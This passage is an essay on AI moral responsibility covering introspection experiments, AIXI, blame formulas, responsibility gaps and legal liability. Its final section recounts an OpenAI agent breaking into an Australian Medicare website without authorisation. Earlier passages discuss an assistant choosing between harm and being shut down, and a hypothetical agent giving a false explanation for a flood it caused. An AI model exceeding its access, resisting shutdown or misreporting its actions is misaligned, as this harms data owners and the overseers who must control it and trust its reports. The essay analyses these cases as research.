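| Model | Noticed an injection | Named the concept | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | not given separately | about 20% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, base model | about 40% | not given | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B, finished assistant | 11% | 5% | 0% |
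| The same, with its tendency to refuse removed | 64% | 24% | 7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 3% | 0% |

The Gemma base model reported injections no more often when they were present than when they were absent, so its 40% rate isn't evidence that it detected them. Macar and colleagues found that another model, OLMo 3.1, could tell the difference only after its developers trained it on preferred and rejected answers. In Šekrst's smaller OLMo model, the same kind of training had reduced direct claims to be conscious. Such training can therefore teach a model what to say about itself and also give it some ability to detect its own states, so a report shaped by training may still reflect those states. The jump from 11% to 64% suggests that learning to deny having thoughts can also hide this ability.

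Qwen3-VL-8B had the opposite problem. It usually detected something but almost never identified it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) finds the same imbalance across earlier work. Lindsey also suspects that models make up many of the details they add, such as a feeling that the thought is "overly intense".

Singh and colleagues doubt that the models are noticing an injection. In Lindsey's design, "someone has altered my activity" and "something here is odd" are true on exactly the same trials. They added trials in which they left the activity alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern with few false alarms on normal trials, also reported injected thoughts on many of the new trials. Even when the models could answer that someone had manipulated the text, they couldn't reliably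 distinguish altered text from altered activity.

Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the original test is not enough to show that a model monitors its own states, though they don't conclude that models can't. A person whose drink someone has spiked may also notice only that something is wrong, and courts don't ask defendants to tell whether the cause was a drug or a fever. Culpability depends more on whether a system can tell what it did from what merely happened.

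Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to that question. He showed the model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and forced it to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". He then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally it replied that the answer was an accident. If he had added the pattern for bread to its activity before the forced answer, it was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it invented a reason for it. Adding the pattern afterwards did not have this effect.

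The model's judgment of whether an output is its own therefore seems to depend on some trace of what it was about to say. Asvin and Lindsey have also found that finished assistants react differently to their own text and to text by other models. These systems somehow distinguish their own output from other text, which counts against Keshet's claim that the architecture rules out self-attribution. But the distinction can fail, and then, rather like the split-brain patient who explained the shovel, the model attributes to itself a word it didn't choose.

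### When the account is false

Suppose a language-model agent replaces the water company's pump program, lets an underpass flood, and later explains that it switched the pumps off to stop them overheating. The logs show that the pumps were cool. The explanation might be a lie, or an honest error produced from a misleading trace, like the reason for "bread". It might also be a stock answer that training made likely because people rate technical explanations highly.

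To show that an agent's explanation was a lie, investigators would need evidence beyond its words that the agent represented the real reason and that the explanation served to hide it. In work that Šekrst discusses, Berg and colleagues weakened internal features connected with deception, and models claimed to have experiences more often. Šekrst thinks it more likely that the models were drawing on human self-descriptions without pretence than that their usual denials are a pretence, as the result might suggest. On Šekrst's reading, the features for deception would have no role.

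The three explanations have different consequences for answerability. If the agent is mistaken about its reasons, it can't give them, and the family must get their answer from the logs. If it is lying, it has the information needed for an honest answer. A lie would be a further wrong, but also better evidence that the agent is the kind of thing one can question. These differences don't settle whether the agent was to blame for the flood, which depends on what guided it at the time.

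### Whether a self-model does any work

A system could describe itself perfectly without ever using the description. Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, therefore define a functional self by what it does. Its four components must work together to guide the agent's behaviour and connect its past with its plans. In the proposed tests, researchers change one component at a time and check whether the agent's later decisions change.

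| Component | Proposed test | What a pass would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-attribution | Attribute the same event or commitment either to the agent or to someone else | Its decisions depend on whether *it* was the one involved |
| Autobiographical memory | Remove or swap one memory | Its past actions affect its later choices |
| Self-model and beliefs | Edit its description of itself | The description guides its plans as well as its answers |
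| Goals and evaluations | Remove an earlier commitment, then offer choices in which keeping it would be costly | It was acting on the commitment and not on a current instruction |

Yoshizawa and Kanai have not run these tests, though they expect many current agents with memory to pass basic versions. The closest existing results bear mainly on the first and third tests. Asvin and Lindsey found that models can recognise their own text, but this does not show that models treat their past actions as commitments. Hao and Ho trained models to adopt different conceptions of themselves, which changed the models' stated choices about being modified or copied, but stated choices are weak evidence of how a model would act.

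*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* reports a stronger result from Douglas and colleagues. An assistant with a given goal had to choose between a harmful action and letting someone shut it down. Changing how the prompt described the assistant's identity affected its choice about as much as changing its goal. This is roughly the effect of self-description on conduct that the third test is meant to detect. But the scenario was artificial, and because the description was in the prompt, the model may have been following it as an instruction. Yoshizawa and Kanai want a test in which nothing reminds the agent of the edited content when it chooses.

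Passing all four tests would be good evidence of self-representation and some evidence of integration, because a memory can't affect a plan unless the two are connected. It would not show that the agent feels anything, as Yoshizawa and Kanai acknowledge. They focus on welfare, arguing that an agent with a functional self may have interests that deserve some moral consideration, since nobody can rule out the theories on which interests don't require feeling.

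Their account fits blame less well, because it ignores history. They define two systems as having the same functional self to the degree that the systems' present memories, beliefs and goals are similar and play similar roles. An invented past counts as part of the self if the system treats it as its own. Suppose engineers wrote a detailed memory of flooding the underpass into a newly built agent. The agent might pass every test, regret the flood and behave more carefully afterwards, even though it had never flooded anything.

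The opposite problem arises if the company restores the guilty agent to a version saved the day before the flood. The restored agent has the same priorities but no memory of what happened. Courts don't accept that kind of forgetting as an excuse from people. A functional self may help explain who can answer for an act, but investigators still need the causal record to find out who did it.

### Which thing is the agent

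Descriptions of these tests all refer to "the model", but it isn't obvious what that is. In *The Pando Problem*, Jan Kulveit compares AI systems to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. Each trunk can be cut down separately, so in one sense it is an individual, but in another sense the whole grove is one. Kulveit thinks people reason badly about AI because they assume its boundaries are as clear as those of a human body.

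There are at least four candidates. The agent could be:

- the weights, the file of numbers that training produces;
- one running instance, such as a single conversation;
- the trained character, like the assistant called Claude;
- the whole system, including its memory, its tools and any other models it calls on.

The same weights can produce several characters, and Kulveit expects that developers could recreate one character with different weights, given enough examples of its behaviour. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) add that a "single" agent is often already a group of instances based on several models. They argue that the first legal question will be which AI performed a given act.

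How integrated an AI system is depends on whether one considers a single conversation or many. Within a single conversation, a language model can usually draw on everything said so far. Neuman and colleagues found that once a model had chosen a side in a moral dilemma, it usually defended its choice when they challenged it. This doesn't fit well with Rousse's complaint that models give in to any objection, though a moral dilemma has no agreed answer to be talked out of. Separate conversations normally share no information, so Keshet's example of a model that takes both sides on promises may show two instances with the same training disagreeing, rather than one agent contradicting itself.

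Copies may still act as a team. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* points out that training can shape which systems act as a unit. Developers could reward two instances of one model for a joint result, or let two different models take turns and reward them as one player. Each would then have an incentive to help the other, whether or not they shared weights. The swarms that worry Hoel and Aguirre might in this way become something like a group agent, even if no single instance knew the whole plan.

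Suppose the water company runs two hundred copies of its new agent, one for each district, and a defect makes all of them overlook flood warnings that arrive as images. One night a single copy receives such a warning, leaves the pumps off, and a driver drowns. The other copies get no warnings and do no harm.

If each running instance is an agent, one agent flooded the underpass and the other 199 have only been lucky, like the twin in Sebo's example who also drove drunk but hit nobody. If the agent is the weights, the agent that flooded the underpass is also running the pumps safely everywhere else, and retraining all the copies corrects only the agent at fault. If the agent is the character, deleting the weights might not get rid of it. If the agent is the whole system, the defect might lie in the software that converts images to text. In that case no model ever received the warning, and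 the failure looks more like the ferry company's than like one careless sailor's.

For a particular act, the running instance together with its memory and tools seems the best candidate for responsibility, because only it received the warning. The weights are a stored file and made no plans.

It also matters what kind of defect the copies share. If none of them can read warnings in images, the copy that flooded the underpass has an excuse, because information about the danger never entered its planning. But if they all read the warning correctly and give almost no weight to drivers, the defect is an attitude rather than an excuse. One could criticise all two hundred copies for that attitude, although only one acted on it with fatal results. If fifty copies flooded fifty roads on the same night, it would be unclear whether there were fifty culprits or one culprit fifty times over, which is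 the puzzle about Lefty and Righty on a larger scale.

Kulveit suggests checking whether any conclusion about AI still holds under different assumptions about what the individual is. Most verdicts on the AI itself depend on how we count agents, but the verdict on the water company does not. If it put two hundred copies of the AI in charge of flood pumps without checking whether they could read a warning, it is to blame however many agents they count as. For this reason, one reader's reply to Kulveit's essay, that moral thinking may have to shift from asking who is to blame to asking how to design better systems, goes too far.

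## Judging a system that has goals but no model of itself

AIXI's definition rules out a self-model, so nobody needs to test it for one. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical ideal of intelligence. Roughly, it is the agent that would collect the most reward on average across all the worlds a computer could simulate. Nobody can build it, since it would need unlimited computing power.

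AIXI acts in steps. At each step it sends an action into its environment and gets back an observation and a reward. To choose an action, it:

1. treats every program that could be producing its observations and rewards as a hypothesis about the environment;
2. discards programs that don't fit what has happened so far, and gives shorter ones more weight;
3. calculates how much reward each action would lead to under each remaining program, assuming that it will also choose the best action at every later step;
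4. performs the action with the highest weighted average, then starts again.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's view that the mind is separate from the physical world. They compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is running her mind. Similarly, AIXI's calculations treat its actions as if they came from outside the environment and nothing could change how it chooses them.

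The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out a consequence now called the anvil problem. *Anvil Problem* quotes his prediction that AIXI and a computable version of it would eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". If AIXI ran on a computer in our world, it could predict how the anvil would fall and what a camera would record as the casing broke. But it has no hypothesis in which that computer chooses its actions. Adding more programs to its list of hypotheses wouldn't help, because no program can compute AIXI, so none can describe a world that contains it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that, for the same reason, AIXI can't correctly model a world that contains another AIXI.

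AIXI can represent its own death in one limited sense. The probabilities it gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying. They treat death as zero reward forever, so AIXI avoids it if its rewards are positive and seeks it if they are negative. One of its hypotheses could be that observations stop whenever an anvil lands on a certain box, but AIXI still can't predict that damage to the box would leave it running and make it choose badly.

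Engineers might try to keep AIXI away from anvils by penalizing it for damage. *The Problem with AIXI* raises the objection that it is too late to punish an agent that has already smashed itself. Small penalties for small knocks might avoid this problem, much as pain teaches children to be careful, but AIXI would then protect the computer it runs on without representing that computer as itself. A system that avoids damage therefore doesn't necessarily have a self-model.

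Wyeth and Hutter also discuss versions of AIXI that do represent themselves to some extent. One of them, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about both its environment and how it chooses, and it learns to predict its own actions. This gives it a self-model in the sense used here.

### One cold night, three controllers

Suppose a care home has an automatic heating controller. On a freezing night the controller switches the boiler off, and a resident dies of cold. The controller could be any of these:

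- a thermostat, which someone has left next to a hot lamp;
- a planner like AIXI, which gets more reward when the heating bill is lower and which predicted the death;
- a language-model agent with orders to cut the bill, which wrote in its log that residents might be in danger and that it was going ahead.

All three are causally responsible for the death. The thermostat lacks the capacity for moral responsibility, since it registers only temperature and has no information about residents.

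The planner has far more information. It could predict the funeral and all the criticism that followed, but these would affect its choice only if they changed its reward. It therefore fails the capacity test for the same reason as the original pump program, which forecast the flood but gave it no weight.

Giving the planner a self-model wouldn't help. If Self-AIXI got the same reward for low bills, it would switch the boiler off too. Changing the goal would help much more. A planner that gave weight to the residents' safety, as the improved pump program does to drivers' safety, would keep the heating on even without a self-model. It would come much closer to being reasons-responsive, but unlike a person, who can be persuaded that she has cared too much about money, it couldn't be persuaded to score outcomes differently.

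The planner's lack of a self-model could still sometimes excuse it, if it were otherwise the kind of thing that can be blamed. Suppose its computer is in the basement, and the cheapest way to deal with a leaking pipe is to let the basement flood. The planner predicts that the water will reach the computer, but not that its later commands will go wrong as a result. The next night the boiler fails and a resident dies. The planner couldn't have foreseen this death, though any caretaker could have. It would have no such excuse for the death on the first night, which it predicted correctly.

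The language-model agent is the hardest to judge. It can discuss moral reasons, and it had noted the danger, but the evidence is mixed on whether models accurately report what guided them. The log makes the agent easier to question because it links the agent to the decision and shows what information the agent had. If the agent has the capacity for responsibility, the log is also strong evidence that it was culpable. Without a log, the agent might be just as culpable, but this would be harder to prove.

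| | Thermostat | Planner rewarded for low bills | Language-model agent with a log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-model | No | No | Probably partial |
| Causal responsibility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Capacity | No | No | Disputed |
| Culpability | No | No | Only if it has the capacity |

### Putting a number on blame

Some computer scientists have tried to define blameworthiness precisely enough for a machine to calculate it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare what an agent did with what it could have done instead. They start with how much the act raised the probability of harm compared with the alternative, then reduce this figure if the alternative would have been a greater burden on the agent. Without this reduction, a man who could have saved someone only by giving up his own life would get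 the highest possible blame score for letting that person die.

In words, their formula is:

blameworthiness = (risk with the act − risk with the alternative) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) ÷ N

If the act was no riskier than the alternative, the score is 0. The person making the judgement chooses the number N, which must be greater than the cost of any available act. The larger N is, the less the cost matters.

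Suppose the pump program's decision to switch off the pumps creates a 0.30 probability that a driver will drown. Leaving them on would have made it 0.05 and cost 2 units more. If N is 10, the score is:

(0.30 − 0.05) × (10 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20

If N were 100, the score would be 0.245, because the cost would hardly count. When there are several alternatives, the final score is the highest that any of them gives. Suppose the program could also have closed the road, at an extra cost of 1, and reduced the risk to 0.01. The score would then rise to 0.29 × 0.9, or about 0.26. The result therefore depends on which options the person judging thinks were available.

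The formula needs a list of options, a risk and a cost for each, and a value for N. It doesn't require a self-model, and the pump program's planner could supply every input except N.

The probabilities don't have to be the agent's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mention a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading the warnings and believes it is safe. They think his blameworthiness should depend on the probability of harm he would have assigned if he had read them. That seems right for doctors, but it also lets the formula score a thermostat. If switching the boiler off changed the risk and cost by the same amounts as in the pump example, the thermostat would score 0.20 too. A night nurse who switched it off by hand to save money would get the same score, but only the nurse is to blame. The formula can compare the acts of something we already consider a responsible agent, but it can't show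 that something is one. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that agents have choices.

The reduction for cost is also hard to apply to machines. Bob gets a lower score because nobody can fairly demand that he give up his life. The 2 units in the pump example are the water company's money, and the program loses nothing by spending them. They may still be a reason to save electricity, but they don't excuse the program the way the threat to his life excuses Bob.

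Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure intention separately. Roughly, an agent intends to affect an outcome if it would have no reason to act were that outcome already settled. If the underpass were certain to stay dry, the pump program would still switch the pumps off to save money, so it didn't intend the flood. The test requires the agent to have goals, but not a model of itself.

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, objects that the formula can leave no one responsible. If each member of a ten-person firing squad is certain that the others will shoot, no member's shot makes the prisoner's death more likely, so they all score 0. Two pump controllers would also score 0 if each were certain that the other would flood the underpass anyway. Beckers therefore adds a second test. An agent whose options all make the outcome equally likely is still responsible if it caused the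 outcome and could have chosen an option less likely to cause it.

The second test applies only when the first doesn't settle the matter. In one of Beckers's examples, a man believes there is a 60% chance that someone else will set off a bomb. He turns on his own switch, which makes the explosion certain. Because of the bomb's wiring, this lowers the chance that his choice will cause the explosion from 60% to 40%. He is clearly responsible, which suggests that making a harm more likely matters more than making oneself less likely to be its cause.

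Beckers's general condition is that an agent believes it could have avoided being responsible by doing something else. The formal definition treats this belief as a comparison between the probabilities attached to different actions, although it sounds like a thought about oneself. A planner only has to keep track of which action it controls, as the pump program does when it marks "pump off" as an option. Beckers is more open than Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner about leaving capacity out. The paper assumes that an AI system has control whenever its program runs correctly, and uses "responsible" to mean something weaker than blameworthy.

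### What to do when the system isn't to blame

If a system lacks the capacity for responsibility, the most obvious response is to look for people to blame. Someone left a lamp by the thermostat, and someone rewarded the planner for low bills without asking how it might reduce them. This works well when those people could have seen the danger, but less well when the system finds a harmful plan that no careful engineer would have expected.

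Another response is to judge what the system did without asking what was in its mind. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin defend this in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024). Courts already judge drivers partly by what a reasonable driver would have done, even if the driver did his best. Ayres and Balkin propose similar objective standards for AI programs, and would hold the people and companies behind the programs responsible for any failure to meet them. They argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with a machine. If a night nurse would have been negligent to switch off the heating, the care home shouldn't escape liability because a program did it instead.

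This approach works equally well for a thermostat and a language-model agent, and it avoids any argument about self-models. But using it doesn't amount to blaming the machine, and courts still have to decide what to compare the machine with. A controller that reads a sensor in every bedroom could reasonably be held to a higher standard than a nurse with forty doors to check.

A third response is to give some AI systems legal duties of their own. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can assign separately. A community could make an AI system liable to sanctions without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious. The paper compares this to maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for the harm it caused. Nobody thinks the ship is conscious,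 but the court can seize it in the harbour even when its owner is abroad or hidden behind several companies.

Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody to sue, but a court could seize the agent's money or "arrest" its software. For that, the agent would need what they call an address, a stable way to identify it and enforce its duties. An entry in a public register might be enough, and people could maintain it, so the agent wouldn't need a self-model.

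For an agent with no owner, this seems a sensible way to compensate victims. For an agent that belongs to a company, it could be harmful, because the company might give the agent very little money and then tell victims to sue it. Leibo and colleagues would reject the question of whether the agent really deserves the sanction, since they think communities confer every kind of personhood, including moral personhood. But a court can sell a ship without believing that the ship deserved it, and the arrangement can be useful even if Gardner is right that no law can create the basic capacity for responsibility.

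Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws block the most direct form of Leibo and colleagues' proposal, but they don't prevent victims from suing the people and companies behind an AI system.

The European Union relies mainly on product liability. Its 2024 directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. If a defect in it kills or injures someone, damages their property or destroys their data, the manufacturer can be liable even if nobody was careless. Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety, so a manufacturer can't escape liability just by showing that the system learned the dangerous behaviour later. The drowned driver's family could probably use these rules if the flood happened in an EU country.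 They would have to show that the program was defective, but not that it understood anything.

### Too few people to blame, or too many

Compensation doesn't settle whether anyone was morally responsible. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn while they operate create a responsibility gap. Their makers can't predict what the machines will do and no longer fully control them, so blaming the makers seems unfair, but the machines aren't to blame either.

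Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons. Suppose a weapon that makes its own decisions bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it could choose the wrong targets, and the officer who sent it out couldn't control which ones it chose. Sparrow also thinks the weapon itself can't be responsible, because nothing anyone did to it would count as punishment. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, since a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths in it.

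In both arguments, the step from "nobody predicted this act" to "nobody is to blame for it" is too quick. An officer who sends out a weapon knowing that its choices are unpredictable may be to blame for what it does, like the man who takes a drug knowing that it could make him violent. This reply is weaker when everyone took reasonable care and nobody had reason to expect that kind of harm. There may then be no one to blame, as in some accidents that involve no AI.

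In *AI and Responsibility: No Gap, but Abundance*, Maximilian Kiener argues that harms caused by AI usually involve too many responsible parties, not too few, and that the practical problem is how to deal with them all. His argument is most convincing about answerability. After the flood, the engineers could explain the goal they wrote, the managers could explain why they approved it, and whoever maintained the road could explain why it had no warning light. The argument is less convincing about blame, because each may have made only a small mistake. The family could get a dozen explanations and still feel that nobody had done anything bad enough to account for the driver's death.

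### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into an Australian government website that researchers use to look up statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to parliament.

OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. Early on 19 June, it turned to the Medicare site and found a way to make the server follow its instructions without a password. The agent read parts of some internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

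The agent's actions caused the breach, but so did OpenAI's decision to run it without those safeguards and with internet access. The site's weak security also made the breach possible, though people don't usually excuse a burglar because the lock was poor.

It is unclear whether the agent had the capacity for responsibility. It kept pursuing its task after failing at the first agency, but a planner like AIXI would do that too. Better evidence would be a record showing that it had recognised the data as off limits and given this some weight. Dana McKay, a researcher at RMIT University, thinks calling the agent "misaligned" is disingenuous, since developers program these models to overcome obstacles. If she is right, the agent's persistence is at least as much evidence about its developers as about the agent.

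The blameworthiness formula gives OpenAI very different scores depending on which decision it covers. OpenAI found the breach in a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. Suppose, for illustration, that one run in a hundred million leads to a break-in. The decision to leave a single run connected to the internet would score almost 0. A billion such runs would lead to about ten break-ins on average, and at least one would be nearly certain, so the decision to leave all of them connected would score close to 1 before any reduction for cost.

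Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner face the same problem with fishermen who together destroy a fish stock. Each fisherman makes little difference and gets a low score, but the group's score is close to 1. They suggest that people judge each fisherman both as an individual and as a member of the group. OpenAI's case is simpler because one company set the policy for all its runs, so it makes sense to judge the policy.

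The burden of taking a precaution matters here too. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that preventing such a hack can be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet (*Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, 2026). That would have kept the agent from its task, which was to find information online. But OpenAI could have allowed it to visit only certain sites, and the burden of that restriction seems a poor excuse for omitting it.

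Criminal law may find it harder to hold OpenAI responsible. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer, told the same publication that unauthorised access to restricted data is a federal offence in Australia, but that an AI agent "has no legal personality" and so can't have the necessary intention or knowledge. Prosecutors would have to prove that the person or company that deployed the agent had them, which he thinks would be very difficult if nobody foresaw what it did. The law professor Lyria Bennett Moses makes a similar point in a Korean news report, 정 (2026), *AI가 접근제한 우회해 호주 정부 비공개 자료 열람⋯책임은 누구에게*. Courts already struggle to work out a company's intentions from those of its staff, and in this case perhaps no human intended the act closest to the crime.

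This is a real gap in criminal liability, but many people could answer for what happened. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company didn't tell the agency that runs the site until 10 September. It sent the news to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff noticed it about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office didn't hear until the following week. People were responsible for each of these delays, whatever the agent understood. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for both its models' unauthorised access to government websites and its own response.

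정 reports that a parliamentary committee asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to appear at a hearing on 1 October. The company instead sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a hearing in Sydney on 6 October (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Kwon apologised and set out new measures to deal with rogue agents.

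The committee had little reason to question the agent. OpenAI could perhaps have restarted the same model, given it the records from June and asked why it had broken in. But unless the model had some other access to its earlier reasoning, it would have had to interpret the records much as a human investigator would. Kwon could answer questions that the agent couldn't, such as why OpenAI had allowed it to reach the site and why the company had taken a month to report the breach.

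Australia expects to introduce national AI standards in 2027 that may require companies to report such breaches. Prosecutors could then hold a company responsible for a late report without having to show what its agent knew.
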